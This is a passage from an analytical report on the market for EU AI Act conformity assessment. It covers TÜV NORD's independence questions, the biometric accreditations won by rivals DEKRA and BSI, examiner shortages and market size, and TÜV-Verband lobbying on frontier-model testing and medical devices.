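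The group also develops AI, including DMT RideGuard, which monitors fairground rides with sensors and AI. A notified body in the group would not breach Article 31 just because a sister company makes such a product, and RideGuard may not be high-risk. But the body could hardly examine a sister company's product without casting doubt on its own independence.

TÜV NORD says in its 2025 management report that it will continue to keep certification and consulting clearly separate, and that it manages accreditation and compliance closely to avoid conflicts and the loss of accreditations. It concedes that it cannot prevent every individual breach of the rules. The UKAS and RvA accreditations give these statements some support, since accreditation bodies normally check impartiality too.

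However, this commitment appears in the passage on the Certification unit, and it is not clear that it extends to TÜVIT. The report also describes a group executive committee that runs the operating business. Its members are the board and one representative from each of the six units, so people responsible for consulting and for certification sit on the same committee. That is normal in a large group and need not break the rules, but an authority would want to know whether any member also manages the notified body, and whether the committee can influence the notified body's decisions on individual certificates.

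## Who are TÜV NORD's competitors, and how much work is there to win?

Two competitors are ahead of TÜV NORD in biometric AI. DEKRA, a testing group based in Stuttgart, and BSI, a British standards and certification company, both obtained accreditations for it in the Netherlands in March 2026. Neither appears to have announced a designation since. There is probably little compulsory work to compete for, and there could be even less if lawmakers take medical devices out of the AI Act's assessment rules.

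### No known designation so far

By early December 2026 there was no credible public report that any member state had designated a notified body under the Act. A company could have entered the NANDO database without publicity, but that seems unlikely. Testing companies advertise much smaller steps, and the first to be designated would very likely announce it.

The Future of Life Institute counted only nine of the 27 member states that had named both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority by 17 June 2026. In its Omnibus proposal, the Commission also promised guidelines on the competences and designation of assessment bodies, and some authorities may prefer to wait for them.

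### DEKRA and BSI

On 10 March 2026 DEKRA (2026) announced that it was the first certification body accredited for biometric AI systems under the Act. The accreditation covers all three biometric types in Annex XIV and came from the RvA, the Dutch accreditation body that had also accredited TÜV NORD for ISO/IEC 42001.

DEKRA said it was now authorised to carry out conformity assessments, and Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*, a trade press report, repeated the claim. The claim is too strong, because the introduction to *Annex XIV* reserves these assessments for designated bodies, and DEKRA did not mention a designation in its announcement.

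Two weeks later BSI (2026), which is unrelated to the German federal office of the same initials, reported a "temporary accreditation" from the RvA for the same three types. It did not say why the accreditation was temporary, but one possible reason is that the harmonised standards for the Act were still missing. If so, DEKRA's accreditation may be temporary too, since the RvA granted it in the same month for the same scope. Both accreditations predate Annex XIV by about four months, so it is unclear how they fit its technology codes, such as the one for generative AI.

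BSI and DEKRA already market the service. BSI advertises "accredited CE certification" for biometric AI on its page *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments*, and DEKRA calls itself an accredited certification body under the Act. Until they become notified bodies, customers can buy only a preliminary examination from them, which may reveal faults early.

In March, DEKRA urged manufacturers to get certified before August 2026. The postponement then gave DEKRA and BSI more time to obtain a designation, but it gave their rivals the same extra time to catch up.

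DEKRA and BSI still have an advantage. An accreditation body has already examined their competence in biometrics, while a German applicant would have to undergo this assessment with DAkkS. They also didn't have to wait for Germany's implementing law. A company normally seeks accreditation in the country where it has its seat, so the accredited companies are presumably Dutch subsidiaries. Team-NB's *Member list on August 4th, 2026* (2026) includes Dutch companies of both groups among the notified bodies for medical devices, as well as a German DEKRA company.

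TÜV NORD could also apply through a subsidiary abroad. Its Swedish company has experience as a notified body, but for medical devices, so the group would have to build a biometrics team there.

### Why a designation abroad matters in Germany

Article 43 lets a provider choose any notified body, including one in another member state. The body does not need a separate designation in each customer's country. If the Netherlands designates DEKRA's Dutch company, a maker of face-recognition software in Munich can hire it and sell the certified software throughout the EU.

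An early rival could also keep the customers it wins, because a provider that switches has to explain its system to a new examiner. TÜV NORD's best protection is probably its existing customers, who may prefer to buy another service from a company they know.

Jacobs and colleagues note the criticism that providers pay the private bodies that assess them. If providers can also choose among bodies in many countries, a lenient body may attract business. Monitoring by the national authorities will prevent this only if the authorities are all similarly strict.

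### The German and Austrian rivals

TÜV NORD's closest competitors, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, are also its partners in TÜV AI.Lab. Sharing test methods saves each of them money, but it means they will have to compete mainly on price, waiting times and customer relationships. DEKRA won its accreditation without being one of the laboratory's founders.

VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, has its own testing institute. TÜV AUSTRIA offers AI testing through TRUSTIFAI. VDE, TÜV AUSTRIA, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland do not appear to have announced accreditations under the AI Act, though they and TÜV NORD may still be preparing applications.

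| Company | Known step towards designation | AI services | Size compared with TÜV NORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEKRA | Dutch accreditation for three biometric types | Assessment of biometric AI | Larger |
| BSI (United Kingdom) | Temporary Dutch accreditation for the same types | Assessment of biometric AI, tests of algorithms and datasets | Smaller |
| TÜV SÜD | None announced | Voluntary attestation of conformity | Larger |
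| TÜV Rheinland | None announced, but lobbies for a strong role for notified bodies | Joint TÜV certificates, presumably from 2027 | Larger |
| VDE | None announced | Not clear | Smaller |
| TÜV AUSTRIA | None announced | AI testing through TRUSTIFAI | Smaller |
| TÜV NORD | None announced | ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, AI tests, advice and courses | Revenue of €1.8 billion in 2025 |

Size probably matters less here than in vehicle inspection. A notified body needs a small team of specialists more than it needs a network of testing stations, and BSI reached the accreditation stage as quickly as the much larger DEKRA. But a large group can pay such specialists for longer before the work arrives.

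### A shortage of examiners

Most of the evidence for a shortage comes from medical devices. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB told the Commission a lack of examiners could "massively hinder" AI regulation. Its members have experience of this from the Medical Devices Regulation, under which they had to seek new designations. The EU later extended manufacturers' deadlines, partly because notified bodies lacked capacity.

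After the political agreement on the Omnibus in May 2026, Team-NB predicted that designation procedures might not begin until early 2027. That would leave about a year and a half to designate the bodies and examine the devices. Team-NB also expected the delay in harmonised standards to make each examination more complex, which would mean the same number of examiners could handle fewer products.

Some things have since gone better than Team-NB expected. Germany's implementing law came into force in July 2026, and the Dutch accreditation body began assessing companies before the Omnibus became law. Existing device examiners can also use the interim power while they wait for designation.

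Other warnings are partly advertising. Nemko, a Norwegian testing company, predicted a bottleneck because few notified bodies would be working by 2 August 2025, and recommended that providers prepare early. None seem to have been working on that date, but this held up no products because providers did not yet need certificates.

A shortage of notified bodies for biometric systems is quite likely at the start. If two bodies are ready in December 2027 and standards are still missing, a few dozen providers could be enough to create a queue. An early notified body could then charge high fees, but the queue would not mean that the market is large.

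### A small market

Demand is low because the Act requires a notified body to examine only a narrow range of AI systems. Harmonised standards and the exemption for systems already on sale will reduce it further. There appears to be no official count of the systems that will need a notified body.

The European Commission puts the provider's additional compliance costs at €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. It is unclear how much of this, if any, is the examiner's fee.

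If TÜV NORD earned that full figure from every system it examined, it would need roughly 440 to 750 systems a year to raise its 2025 revenue by 1%. Its Digital & Semiconductor unit, which includes its AI testers, is much smaller and would need only about 30 to 50 for the same percentage increase. The real fee could be far lower, or higher if the estimate leaves out third-party assessment. On these numbers, compulsory AI examinations would be a minor business for the group but could be worthwhile for the unit.

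Many of the compulsory examinations will probably be of medical devices. A newcomer will find it hard to win this work because manufacturers have little reason to change examiners just for the AI, so an established body can earn more from its existing customers.

The final Omnibus helped such bodies by keeping the checks on data, as BSI (2026) had asked in a position paper. The checks add work to each examination but do not increase the number of products that need one.

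The possible shortage and the small market point to different strategies. A company that already has experts and procedures can profit from entering biometrics early. A company that would first have to hire a team may not recover the cost from compulsory work alone, especially if standards arrive soon after the duties begin. TÜV NORD could spread the cost over its voluntary tests, which require many of the same people.

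### What the TÜV-Verband wants

Lawmakers largely decide how much of this work there is, so testing companies try to influence them. The TÜV-Verband wants the EU to keep the current examinations and add new ones.

In July 2026, TÜV-Verband welcomed Germany's implementing law in *KI-MIG*. It praised the decision to concentrate market surveillance at the Bundesnetzagentur and called for capable supervisory authorities to be in place quickly. Strict supervision protects users, but it would also help the association's members, because a provider that expects inspections has more reason to pay for a test beforehand.

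The TÜV-Verband's most ambitious demand, made in September 2026, is that independent bodies test the safety of frontier models (the most powerful general-purpose AI models) before companies release them. *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, a white paper the association wrote with TÜV AI.Lab, also calls for more testing expertise and a binding international safety framework.

The safety argument is that developers have a commercial interest in passing their own tests, and a mistake in one model can spread to every product built on it. But notified bodies do not examine general-purpose models as such under the AI Act, so the proposal could open a new market for the association's members. It is also doubtful that they could do the work today. Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities requires different skills from certifying a lift, and the white paper seems to acknowledge this gap by calling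 for more expertise.

### The dispute over medical devices

The TÜV-Verband has defended the May 2026 Omnibus compromise, in which the Council and Parliament kept medical devices fully within the AI Act. The Commission's plan to reform device law reopens that decision, because it would move the devices to Section B of Annex I. As EU health ministers began a meeting in Dublin on 30 September, the association warned of a "sector exit", according to its *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*. Mathea Essinger, who heads its Brussels office, said the reform must not become a pretext for removing AI rules.

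Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform on 3 December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The TÜV-Verband responded the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent examinations could create new risks for patients. Parliament still has to reach an agreement with the Council before the reform can become law.

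The association's members would lose business if there were fewer examinations. The aims listed in its German lobby register entry on the reform, *Überarbeitung der Medizinprodukteverordnung MDR 2017/745/EU* (Lobbyregister, 2026), include patient safety, preserving independent examination and preventing the abolition of recertification, which brings examiners repeat orders.

Its safety concern has support from the German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer, 2026), which does not earn money from testing. The medical association objects that under the Commission's wording, future device rules would only have to take the AI Act's requirements "into account". It fears this would permit lower requirements, and wants the law to mention human oversight and the duties of device operators. If lawmakers insist on moving the devices to Section B, the doctors want the move to wait until replacement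 rules are in force.

Business associations argue that the present rules cost too much and overlap. DIHK (2026), the umbrella organisation of the German chambers of commerce, says relief is urgent because the two device regulations have made requirements much stricter and the AI Act adds overlapping rules for software. E-HEALTH-COM (2026) reports that ZVEI, which represents the electrical and digital industry, supports the move to Section B so that device law alone sets out the whole assessment. In its Lobbyregister entry, *AI-Act für Medizinprodukte mit MDR verzahnen, MDR als lex specialis bestätigen* (2026), the medical technology association BVMed asks for device law to take precedence and for 24 more months. The associations' members include companies that pay for examinations, so they have a financial interest too.

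The complaint about duplication is stronger for the rules than for the examination, which is already a single procedure. Team-NB expected that developers would have to do the same things if the devices moved to Section B, because the AI requirements would reappear in device law. That depends on lawmakers copying the requirements in full, which the doctors doubt they will do. The doctors propose writing the replacement rules first, which would give manufacturers a single law without leaving a gap in protection.

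The argument about delay is harder to dismiss. If devices stay fully under the AI Act, the notified bodies that examine them may have to go through the new designation process, which Team-NB expects to be slow.

The outcome affects how useful an AI Act designation would be to TÜV NORD. If devices move to Section B, the group's Swedish company could still examine the AI in them under device law, without an AI Act designation. The main reasons to apply for one would then be biometrics, where DEKRA and BSI are ahead, and the products remaining in Section A, such as lifts and pressure equipment.
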